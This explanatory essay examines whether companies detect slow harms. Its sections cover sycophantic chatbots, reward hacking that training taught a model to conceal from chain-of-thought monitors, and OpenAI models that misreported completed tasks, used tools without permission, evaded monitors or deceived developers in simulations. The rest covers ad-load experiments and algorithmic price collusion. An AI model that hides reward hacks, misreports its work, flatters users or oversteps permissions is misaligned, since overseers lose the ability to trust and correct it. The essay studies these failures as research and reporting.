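*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found a similar pattern for political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

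Both teams assigned people to chatbots at random, which makes the short-term effects convincing. But the experiments cannot show whether a person who feels more certain after ten minutes will forget the conversation within a week, or return to the chatbot every day and become more certain each time. The teams also measured dependence mostly by people's stated willingness to return, which is much weaker than an inability to stop.

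*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a longer trial, which followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants were assigned to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different topics of conversation. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and spent less time with others. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The trial also did not compare a flattering model with a frank one. To measure the slow effect of flattery, a company would need a holdout that compared a less sycophantic model with the usual one.

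OpenAI can at least estimate how many people may be at risk. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is roughly 1.2 million people. It also estimated that its latest update had cut unsuitable replies in such conversations by about 80%. Outsiders could not have made either estimate. But the first does not show how many of these people the chatbot harmed, and the second covers only what the model wrote, not what happened to users afterwards.

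### The lawsuits

Claims about longer-term harm have reached the courts. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, made him dependent on it over several months, validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. In November 2025 two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

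OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, that he had been at risk before he started using it, and that it had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company called the later cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and direct people to support. The complaints and the company's replies are claims by opposing parties and don't establish what caused any of the deaths.

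Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. If his parents' account is correct, the harm came from an earlier version of GPT-4o that had drawn no comparable public outcry, and the rollback did not remove the cause.

On the day of the Raine suit, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Tests built on single questions would tend to miss this fault. Chat records make these cases easier to trace than the gradual change that Li and colleagues imagined, but no one can tell from the records what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

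### When a penalty hides the fault

A correction can also make a fault harder to find. In October 2026, Google described an example involving reward hacking, where a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For instance, it might write code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking.

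Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examined a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

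Suppose that the model began with 100 hacks in every 1,000 solutions and that hacks then rose by the same 26%, to 126. It would have mentioned about 89 hacks at the start and about 80 at the end, so the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Someone who relied on the mentions would think that hacking had fallen by a tenth, and someone who only counted suspicious words would see a fall of 61%.

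In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which may have increased for other reasons as training went on. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cited the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

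The notice step usually fails because nobody has measured the harm. In this run a measure existed, but trying to reduce the harm made it unreliable, much as Wentworth's developers emptied the error dashboard by making the software fail silently. The loss is serious because the measure had worked well. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught reward hacking in programming tasks much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. It also found that strong training pressure against the monitor could teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

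Something similar could happen with flattery. If a company penalized only obvious praise, a model might drop the compliments but still leave out objections the user would dislike. A missing objection is harder to spot than a compliment. None of the evidence on GPT-5 shows this happened, but a lower score on a sycophancy test would not by itself rule it out.

Tests may also be developed only after a model is released. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at release because no test for it existed yet.

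Google's example also gives some reason for hope. The company found the problem by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions, which the penalty had not made any harder to inspect, and then published the result. Developers who keep at least one measure out of training can still notice a fault that no longer appears in the others. For flattery, though, that measure would have to be something like the quality of users' decisions, which is far harder to check than code.

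### The model that OpenAI did not release

The optimists' best evidence is OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training (training models to act as people intend). It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities as a reason for caution. The pause carried a commercial risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue without slowing down.

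When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that it had also begun to require an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. Astra did well on some tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, it produced about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

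Half as many flags probably means better behaviour, but the model had also become harder to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model had more control over what appeared in its reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. If the flags came partly from reading that reasoning, some of the drop could reflect missed cases. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models and used fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets that it described as real.

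OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help but had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Both findings came from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and also appear in Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

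In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that users liked, despite its testers' doubts. This time it withheld a more capable model because of what its researchers had found, before any customer had used it. It had promised in May 2025 that deception could block a release, and it kept that promise despite the commercial drawbacks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came just before the company's annual developer event and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson also doubts that the announcement was a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

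LeCun's view predicts this behaviour, while a simple version of the critics' view does not. But these were faults that tests can catch. A false report about a completed task can show up within a single session, and a business customer has good reason to object to it. A model that slowly made its users more dependent could pass the same tests, and its users might be pleased with it.

Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called the decision a delay, which is partly right, because OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults. Jackson credits the company for its choice but objects that a private firm under commercial pressure made it alone, and that competitors may choose differently. He adds that OpenAI had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He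 argues that with no regulator to assess the models, the public has to take the company's word that it will fix the faults.

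## Slow harms that companies found because they lost money by them

Too many advertisements or notifications can drive users away, but so gradually that a two-week test will miss most of the effect. Google, Pandora and Facebook each ran experiments long enough to measure the loss, and Google and Facebook changed their systems as a result. These are the strongest cases for LeCun's view that companies correct slow, diffuse failures as well as sudden ones.

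The three systems worked differently. Google ranked ads partly by predicting which ones people would click, and Pandora inserted ads according to fixed timer rules. Companies mostly use supervised ranking to choose notifications, although Facebook has also used reinforcement learning.

### Google and the ads people learned to skip

An extra ad on a page of search results gives people one more thing to click, so it tends to do well in a short A/B test. But if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to skip all of them, which Google's staff call "ads blindness". In an invented example, a page with three ads gets 30 ad clicks per 1,000 searches, and a fourth ad raises this to 34 at once. Users who see four ads eventually become 15% less inclined to click, and half of the remaining change happens each month. After two weeks the page still gets about 32.5 clicks, so the fourth ad looks like a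 success. After three months it gets 29.5, fewer than it got with three ads.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running the test for longer is not enough. A long test mixes the immediate effect of the ads with the effect of habits that users have learned. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system. These shifts can easily hide the effect of the habits. The Google researchers found it practically impossible to correct for the shifts statistically, so they redesigned the experiment.

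Their first design added a "post-period", in which both groups see the same ads again after the test. In the example, everyone would go back to three ads, and the people who were used to four would click about 26 times per 1,000 searches while the others clicked 30 times. Since the ads are now identical, the gap must come from what people learned earlier. But this design gives a result only after the treatment ends, which may take months.

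The second design removes this delay. Google tells browsers apart by cookies, small files that websites store on them. Each day it drew a fresh sample of cookies from a large pool that almost always saw the normal ads. In the example, it would show this sample four ads and compare its clicks with those from cookies that had seen four ads every day. Both groups would see the same page, but only the second would be used to it. After three months the first group would click 34 times and the second 29.5 times, and Google could watch the gap grow from week to week.

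Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved along similar curves towards a new level, which could be higher or lower than before. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that the main cause was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages they linked to. This also helped to answer the worry that long-lived cookies might belong to unusual users, because there is no reason to expect ad quality to predict such a bias.

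Google then changed its objective, adding each ad's long-term effect on users to its ad-ranking formula in 2011. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. They worked in Google's ads group and gave no revenue figures, but their experiments were well designed, and Google had little reason to halve its mobile ads unless it believed the results. By its own account, Google completed all five steps of correction.

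The restraint may not have lasted. In 2015, the year the research appeared, Google decided to test a fourth ad at the top of its results, according to The Star's *Google search upgrades make it harder for websites to win traffic* (2020). Unnamed sources told the outlet that some employees had objected that this could lower the quality of results, and one said the company was under pressure to meet Wall Street's growth expectations. A fourth ad could have passed Google's own long-term tests if it was good enough, but even a company that has measured a slow harm has to decide again whether to hold back each time it wants more revenue.

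### Pandora's 21 months

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a much longer experiment from June 2014 to April 2016, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Pandora randomly assigned 19% of its listeners, almost 35 million people, to ten groups. A control group of 10% heard the usual ads. Nine groups of 1% each had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. Pandora could not always sell every slot, and it changed the ads only in its mobile app, so the group with the most ads heard about 5.0 an hour and the group with the fewest heard 2.7.

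In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. These gaps had grown slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and by 0.07% at the end. A test of a month or two could therefore have underestimated the harm by a factor of three.

Of the listening hours lost to extra ads, about 42% came from people listening on fewer days, 40% from people who had stopped listening altogether by the final month, and only 18% from shorter sessions. Such habits take time to change. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening also took over a year to settle.

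Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate these effects from Pandora's ordinary records, using only the 18 million listeners in the control group, and got wrong answers. When they compared the same people before and after, they overestimated the effect of ads on listening time by a factor of almost three. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours exhaust the supply and then hear fewer ads, so heavy listening reduces the number of ads per hour, just as more ads reduce listening. In the ordinary records, more ads also appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that they increased them. Without a randomized comparison, Pandora could easily have failed at the attribution step, even with detailed data on millions of people.

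It is unknown whether Pandora repaired anything, because it let the researchers publish on condition that they did not discuss what the company should do. The results also don't clearly favour fewer ads. One more ad per hour is about 28% more than the usual 3.6, but listening falls by only about 2%, so Pandora would still play roughly 25% more ads in total. It would also gain some subscribers at $4.99 a month, though it would lose more than twice as many listeners. The extra ads may therefore have been worth running, even though the slow harm was three times what a short test would have shown.

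Slow effects can also be smaller than early ones. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) found over three months that the long-term effect of ads was much smaller than the short-term one.

### Fewer notifications

Extra notifications pose the same problem as extra ads. They bring some people back to the app today, so a short test favours sending more. But people who get irrelevant notifications learn to ignore notifications or switch them off. Eugene Yan notes in *Push Notifications* that the company may then permanently lose that way of reaching them.

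Facebook tested the opposite approach for more than a year by sending people only the notifications it judged relevant. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), citing an account by Meta's own analysts, reports that the time people spent on Facebook fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. The paper does not give the size of either change. A short test can make the harm from ads look too small, but here it would have led a manager to cancel a change that was good for the company and probably for its users.

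Other companies have had similar results. Pinterest randomly assigned each user a maximum number of notifications per week and trained a model on the responses. It used the assigned maximum rather than the number actually sent because someone who unsubscribes on Monday receives few notifications that week, which makes it look as if sending few causes people to unsubscribe. With the model, Pinterest sent 6–24% fewer notifications, and measures of engagement rose 1–3%. Twitter waited two months before measuring the effect of its notification limits, because it expected people who received many notifications to respond at first and then lose interest.

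Instagram has cut notifications at least twice. Meta (2022) reported a substantial reduction with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports another reduction, along with a higher click-through rate. The higher rate is weaker evidence than the steady engagement, since removing notifications that people seldom click raises the rate automatically.

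The companies did not necessarily adopt restraint as a goal. Pinterest's model, for example, sent fewer e-mails to the site's keenest users, who would have come back anyway, and more to people who visited only occasionally.

### Predicting slow effects from short tests

Companies cannot run every test for a year. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments each year, most for a few weeks or less, and try to predict long-term effects from early ones. Sigerson and colleagues collected what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities knew about how well this works.

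Their findings mostly support the optimists. The experts agreed that effects seldom switch between good and bad over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months. The early effect on a measure often predicted its later value as well as any elaborate formula did.

The experts expected reversals mainly from changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and some tests of prices. Of these, content quality matters most for news feeds. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and increased after three months. Facebook removed some quality rules from the feeds of a random group of users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that this group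 was more active after one month but less active after two years.

The long tests on record are also a biased sample. Companies stop tests that are going badly, and they save their longest tests for major changes. Netflix's comparison ended after two months, and at that point in Pandora's test most of the effect had yet to appear.

The standard way to predict later effects is a "surrogate index", a formula that estimates a user's later behaviour from early behaviour. It assumes that the new version affects later behaviour only through the early behaviour the company measured, and that the link between early and late behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Both assumptions can fail, and Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found signs that they do in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash.

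Their alternative treats each past experiment as a single observation. It finds past experiments whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days and uses them to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55. This is a sensible improvement, but it can predict only those delayed effects that some earlier experiment ran long enough to capture. Fifty-five days is less than a sixth of the time that Pandora's listeners took to settle.

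Any such prediction is also a proxy, and companies can exploit it like any other. One of the experts described a team that knows users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, seven-day activity rises but no longer predicts 60-day activity. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

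### Why small effects need large experiments

Even a long experiment can miss a small effect, because two random groups of people always differ a little by chance. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and they want an 80% chance (called "power") of detecting one that does. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. With *n* people in each group, the typical chance difference between the averages is √(2/*n*). To meet both conventions, *d* must be about 2.8 times as large as this, which gives

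*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD therefore takes about 63 people in each group, detecting one of 0.1 SD takes 1,570, and detecting one of 0.03 SD takes 17,400. The number of people needed quadruples each time the effect halves.

People vary enormously in how much they listen to Pandora, so the difference in listening time between the group with the most ads and the control group was only about 0.009 standard deviations, judging by Pandora's published figures. An experiment would need about 180,000 people per group to detect that difference. If the early effect was a third as large, it would need about 1.6 million per group, nearly as many as the 1.8 million in each of Pandora's smaller groups. Very few organizations outside the largest platforms could run an experiment that large.

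Companies record listening time automatically, but they have to survey people to measure well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take 6,280 completed surveys in each group, and detecting one of 0.02 SD would take 39,250.

Small effects can matter when they reach many people. Suppose well-being follows a bell curve and a product lowers it by 0.03 standard deviations for 100 million users. The number of users more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise by over 160,000, from about 2.28 million to 2.44 million.

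If instead the whole 0.03 SD came from a tenth of the users, each of them would be worse off by 0.3 SD. An experiment on those users alone would need only about 175 people per group, but the company would first have to identify them.

### What a holdout can miss

Holdouts solve some of these problems. Facebook's experiment platform keeps a group of users out of its other tests to measure the tests' combined effect. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used this group for a nine-year study of advertising. A holdout also lets a company measure a harm it did not expect when it made the change, as long as the group still exists.

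But a holdout has to last as long as the harm takes to develop. If Pandora had ended its experiment after two months, it would have missed two-thirds of the effect, no matter how many listeners it included. Keeping a holdout is also expensive, because engineers must maintain an old version and some users go without improvements. If the company keeps updating the version everyone else uses, the final difference reflects many changes, and the company may not be able to tell which one did the harm.

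The comparison also misses harm that spreads to people outside the treated group. A new feed might reward angry headlines, so that publishers write more of them. Users in the holdout keep the old feed, but they read the same publishers and talk to the same friends. If the new feed directly makes its users 1 point angrier, and the change in publishing makes everyone 3 points angrier, the experiment will find a difference of 1 point, although the new feed's users are 4 points angrier. A larger sample would not correct this error. Cunningham and colleagues note this limit in several platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on the feed's readers but not on their peers or the people who produce the posts.

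This was probably a minor problem for Pandora, because one person's ads have little effect on what another person hears. It is much more serious in politics, news and social life, where people constantly influence each other.

### Harms that do not reduce use

Google stood to lose ad clicks, Pandora lost listening hours, and Facebook had been losing time that people would have spent on the site. In each case the harm showed up in a quantity that the company already tracked and wanted to raise, so nobody had to persuade it to measure the harm or care about the result.

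How much people use a platform is a poor measure of what they dislike about it, though. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users in which a browser extension hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Their time on the platform rose by only 6%. The company's usage figures would look much the same whether people hardly mind the ads or mind them but stay because their friends are there.

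Some harms may increase use. If a feed keeps people up late, or a chatbot gradually replaces their friends, they will probably spend more time with it. A years-long holdout with millions of people could measure that extra time very accurately, but the company would count it as a benefit.

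## Pricing algorithms and collusion

Buyers and journalists noticed the $23.7 million book because the price was absurd. Drivers who pay slightly too much for petrol and tenants who pay slightly too much rent usually can't tell, and the extra money goes to the company that chose the pricing software. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above what competing sellers would charge. Sellers can keep prices that high by secret agreement, which is illegal, or by tacit collusion, which involves no agreement or communication. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, note that in most countries a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law, even if tacit collusion follows.

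Software could raise prices in two ways. Programs that learn from their own profits might begin to collude tacitly on their own. The evidence for this comes from simulations and German petrol stations. Or competitors might give their private data to a shared adviser, as American landlords allegedly did with the software company RealPage.

### Why undercutting stops paying

Competition normally lowers prices because a seller who undercuts a rival takes its customers. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple market in which two sellers have no costs and 60 customers each buy one item from the cheaper seller if the price is 4 or less. If both sellers charge 4, they split the customers and earn 4 × 30 = 120 each. If one drops to 3, it wins all 60 customers and earns 3 × 60 = 180.

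If the rival stays at 4, a seller always earns more by undercutting. But suppose that after an undercut, both sellers charge 1 for one period and then go back to 4. The undercutter then earns 180 + 30 = 210 over the two periods, compared with 240 for staying at 4. Undercutting is now less profitable, unless the seller values profit in the next period less than two-thirds as much as profit in this one.

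If the rival took two periods to respond, undercutting would pay again, because the undercutter would earn 180 + 180 + 30 = 390 instead of 360. Software that checks competitors' prices all day can make high prices easier to sustain because it responds sooner. A programmer could write such a response as a fixed rule, but economists have worried more about programs that learn it on their own.

### How a program can learn this

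Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it may face (the state, *s*) and a column for each price it may charge (the action, *a*). The cell *Q*(*s*, *a*) holds its current estimate of all the profit, now and later, that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After the program charges a price, earns a profit π and reaches a new situation *s′*, it updates the cell:

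new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × highest *Q* in the row for *s′*]

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest experience, and the discount factor δ determines how much future profit counts.

Suppose that α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, and that a seller earns 5 per period while both sellers keep prices high. Doing so forever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 100. An undercut earns 8 immediately but leads to a price war, a situation worth only 90. If the cell for undercutting also starts at 100, one update changes it to

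0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 90) ≈ 99.0.

With repeated trials it approaches 93.5, and the program learns to choose the high price, although nobody programmed it to collude or to expect price wars. It can learn this only by sometimes trying prices that look bad, so it chooses some prices at random, less often as training goes on.

### The simulations of 2020

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs sell similar but not identical products in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products about 1.93. The programs chose from 15 prices covering slightly more than this range and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Each program therefore had to learn 3,375 values, one for each of the 15 prices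 in each of 225 possible situations. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

The economists measured the outcome with a profit index,

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π̄ is a seller's average profit after training, π_N its profit under competition and π_M its profit under monopoly. The index is 0 at competition and 1 at monopoly. In this market, π_N is about 0.223 and π_M about 0.337, so an index of 0.85 means a profit of about 0.32, or 44% more than under competition.

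Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of exploration, the index ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting the economists studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. It stayed above 70% when one seller had much lower costs than the other, but fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because badly trained programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both prices then rose back to the old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. The index was much lower when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profit. At a discount factor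 of 0.35 it was 16%, and up to 12 points of that could arise because the programs had only 15 prices to choose from. The index rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which theory did not predict. Still, the large drop supports the collusion explanation, because programs cannot use threats to keep prices high if they can't remember a price cut or give little weight to the later losses it causes.

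### Do the programs punish each other?

Six years later, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) challenged this interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same price war when they forced one program to cut its price. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other program cut its own price, much as it had after an undercut, although a cartel would have no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more.

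The paper acknowledges that a rule against any departure from the usual price could also produce this response. It therefore traces what would happen from each of the 225 possible pairs of starting prices. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led back to the same prices or cycle of prices. Because these programs would have recovered from any disturbance, their recovery after a price cut is weak evidence of a special response to cheating.

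The researchers also calculated the best way to exploit each trained program. Undercutting the rival for a single period lost money in 92% of pairs, in line with the earlier result. But a longer plan that accounted for the rival's reactions raised profit by an average of 17.5%. On this account, prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find the better plan. The gain was still 10.4% in a small check of five pairs trained for as long as in the original experiment.

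This dispute matters little to customers, because prices in the new simulations settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, whatever kept them there. But it affects how easily a better program could break the pattern and which remedies might work. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) greatly reduced collusion in simulations by penalizing programs for behaving differently after a rival's undercut. Its mathematical guarantee covers only high prices that depend on threats of punishment, so it may not apply to prices that last because no program tries undercutting them. Sellers would also have little reason to install a penalty that lowers their own profit.

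An earlier dispute was about how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion*, arguing that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Their reply does not answer the 2026 criticism, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used random exploration.

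### How long it takes, and under what conditions

With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs' behaviour took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. At one period an hour, that is 97 years. Profits began to rise much earlier, but few companies would let a program set random prices for even a year.

A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a competitor it had not trained against. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs that had not trained together, the index dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time because the programs kept learning. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, put such recoveries at roughly 40,000 periods, still about four and a half years at one period an hour.

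Luo and colleagues then examined which pretrained programs a rational seller would choose with limited time. Collusion could still be rational when sellers had equal costs, but it weakened as the time got shorter, and unequal costs reduced it substantially. Collusion can also depend on the number of available prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number from 15 to 200, average prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues still found an index of 70% with 100 prices, but their index measured profit instead of price, and they trained the programs until their behavior was stable.

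Newer programs learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested neural networks, which can apply the result of one price to similar prices, whereas Q-learning updates one table cell at a time. Some pairs of programs reached stable high prices in about 50,000 periods, roughly twenty times faster than Q-learning. That is still slow for a business, because it would take about six years if each period lasted an hour. In 36% of the tests, the rival's response made undercutting for one period unprofitable. Frick warns that such programs often fail to learn anything useful.

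Language models need far less time to raise prices above the competitive level. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers each used a cheap language model to set prices for 200 periods, which is just over eight days at one period an hour. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention coordination. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

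The models may have been quick because they had already learned a lot about business from their training text. Real competitors may use different models, but mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive, and markets with two GPT sellers never settled. Slow learning is therefore no longer a good general reason to doubt that collusion is possible, though how likely it is in practice still depends heavily on the program and the market.

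The effect of pricing programs also depends on how people use them. Normann and colleagues gave 200 laboratory participants the option of using a program that had learned to collude, while another 100 set prices themselves. By the last of five games, prices were lower in the groups with access to the program, because participants had overridden it or undercut competitors who relied on it. Human control might prevent much of the harm, but according to Clark and Ershov, software developers report that most of their customers let the programs run without intervention.

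### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany. Pricing software that its developers described as AI became widely available there in 2017. The developers disclose little about how it works, although many such products probably use reinforcement learning. A disclosure policy gave the economists detailed public records of each station's prices, but they had no record of which stations had bought the software.

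They therefore looked for abrupt changes in how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, report in a summary of the study that about 20% of stations met this test, and that most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as one would expect if the software caused them.

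Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. A manager might buy it just as a new housing estate brings more customers, which would have raised margins anyway. To reduce this problem, the economists predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may encourage or subsidize new technology across its stations, regardless of local conditions.

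On this basis, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15% on average. There was no such increase at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since an early draft by Assad and co-authors estimated it at 28% for markets with two stations.

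Better predictions of demand would have helped stations without competitors too, so the results suggest that the software weakened competition. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station also became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. That resembles deterrence more closely than the behaviour Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in simulations. However, the economists could not inspect the programs, and neighbouring stations may have bought the same one. The economists knew of no direct evidence that any of the companies had broken the law.

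Margins rose gradually, over a couple of years according to Frick. Q-learning as slow as that in the 2020 simulations would have taken decades at one price change an hour. If learning caused the increase at all, the stations' software must have learned in some other way.

Economists found the effect, rather than drivers or regulators. They circulated their first results about three years after the software became widely available and published the final version after seven. Drivers were unlikely to notice the effect. If a station's margin was normally 8 cents a litre, an increase of almost 40% would add about 3 cents a litre, or about €1.60 for a 50-litre tank, and changes in the oil price could easily hide an increase that small.

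The stations had no reason to look for a problem, because they had bought the software to raise their margins. Clark and Ershov note that the average increase was in line with the gains that software developers claimed. Even a careful A/B test could have failed to reveal the cause. A company that tried the software at one station would have seen no change in its margin if the competitor across the road had not adopted it. If both had adopted it, the company would have seen higher profits but could not have told from its own accounts how much came from weaker competition.

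### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to apartment owners and managers. According to the lawsuits against it, competing landlords gave it private information about their leases, and it used the combined data to recommend what each should charge. Lawyers call this arrangement "hub and spoke". Competitors who follow one adviser with access to all their figures may charge much the same as they would in a cartel, even if no program has discovered collusion by trial and error. The suits mainly concern the shared data and the common adviser, although Sivachandran and Paleja present RealPage as an example of programs that learned to behave like a cartel.

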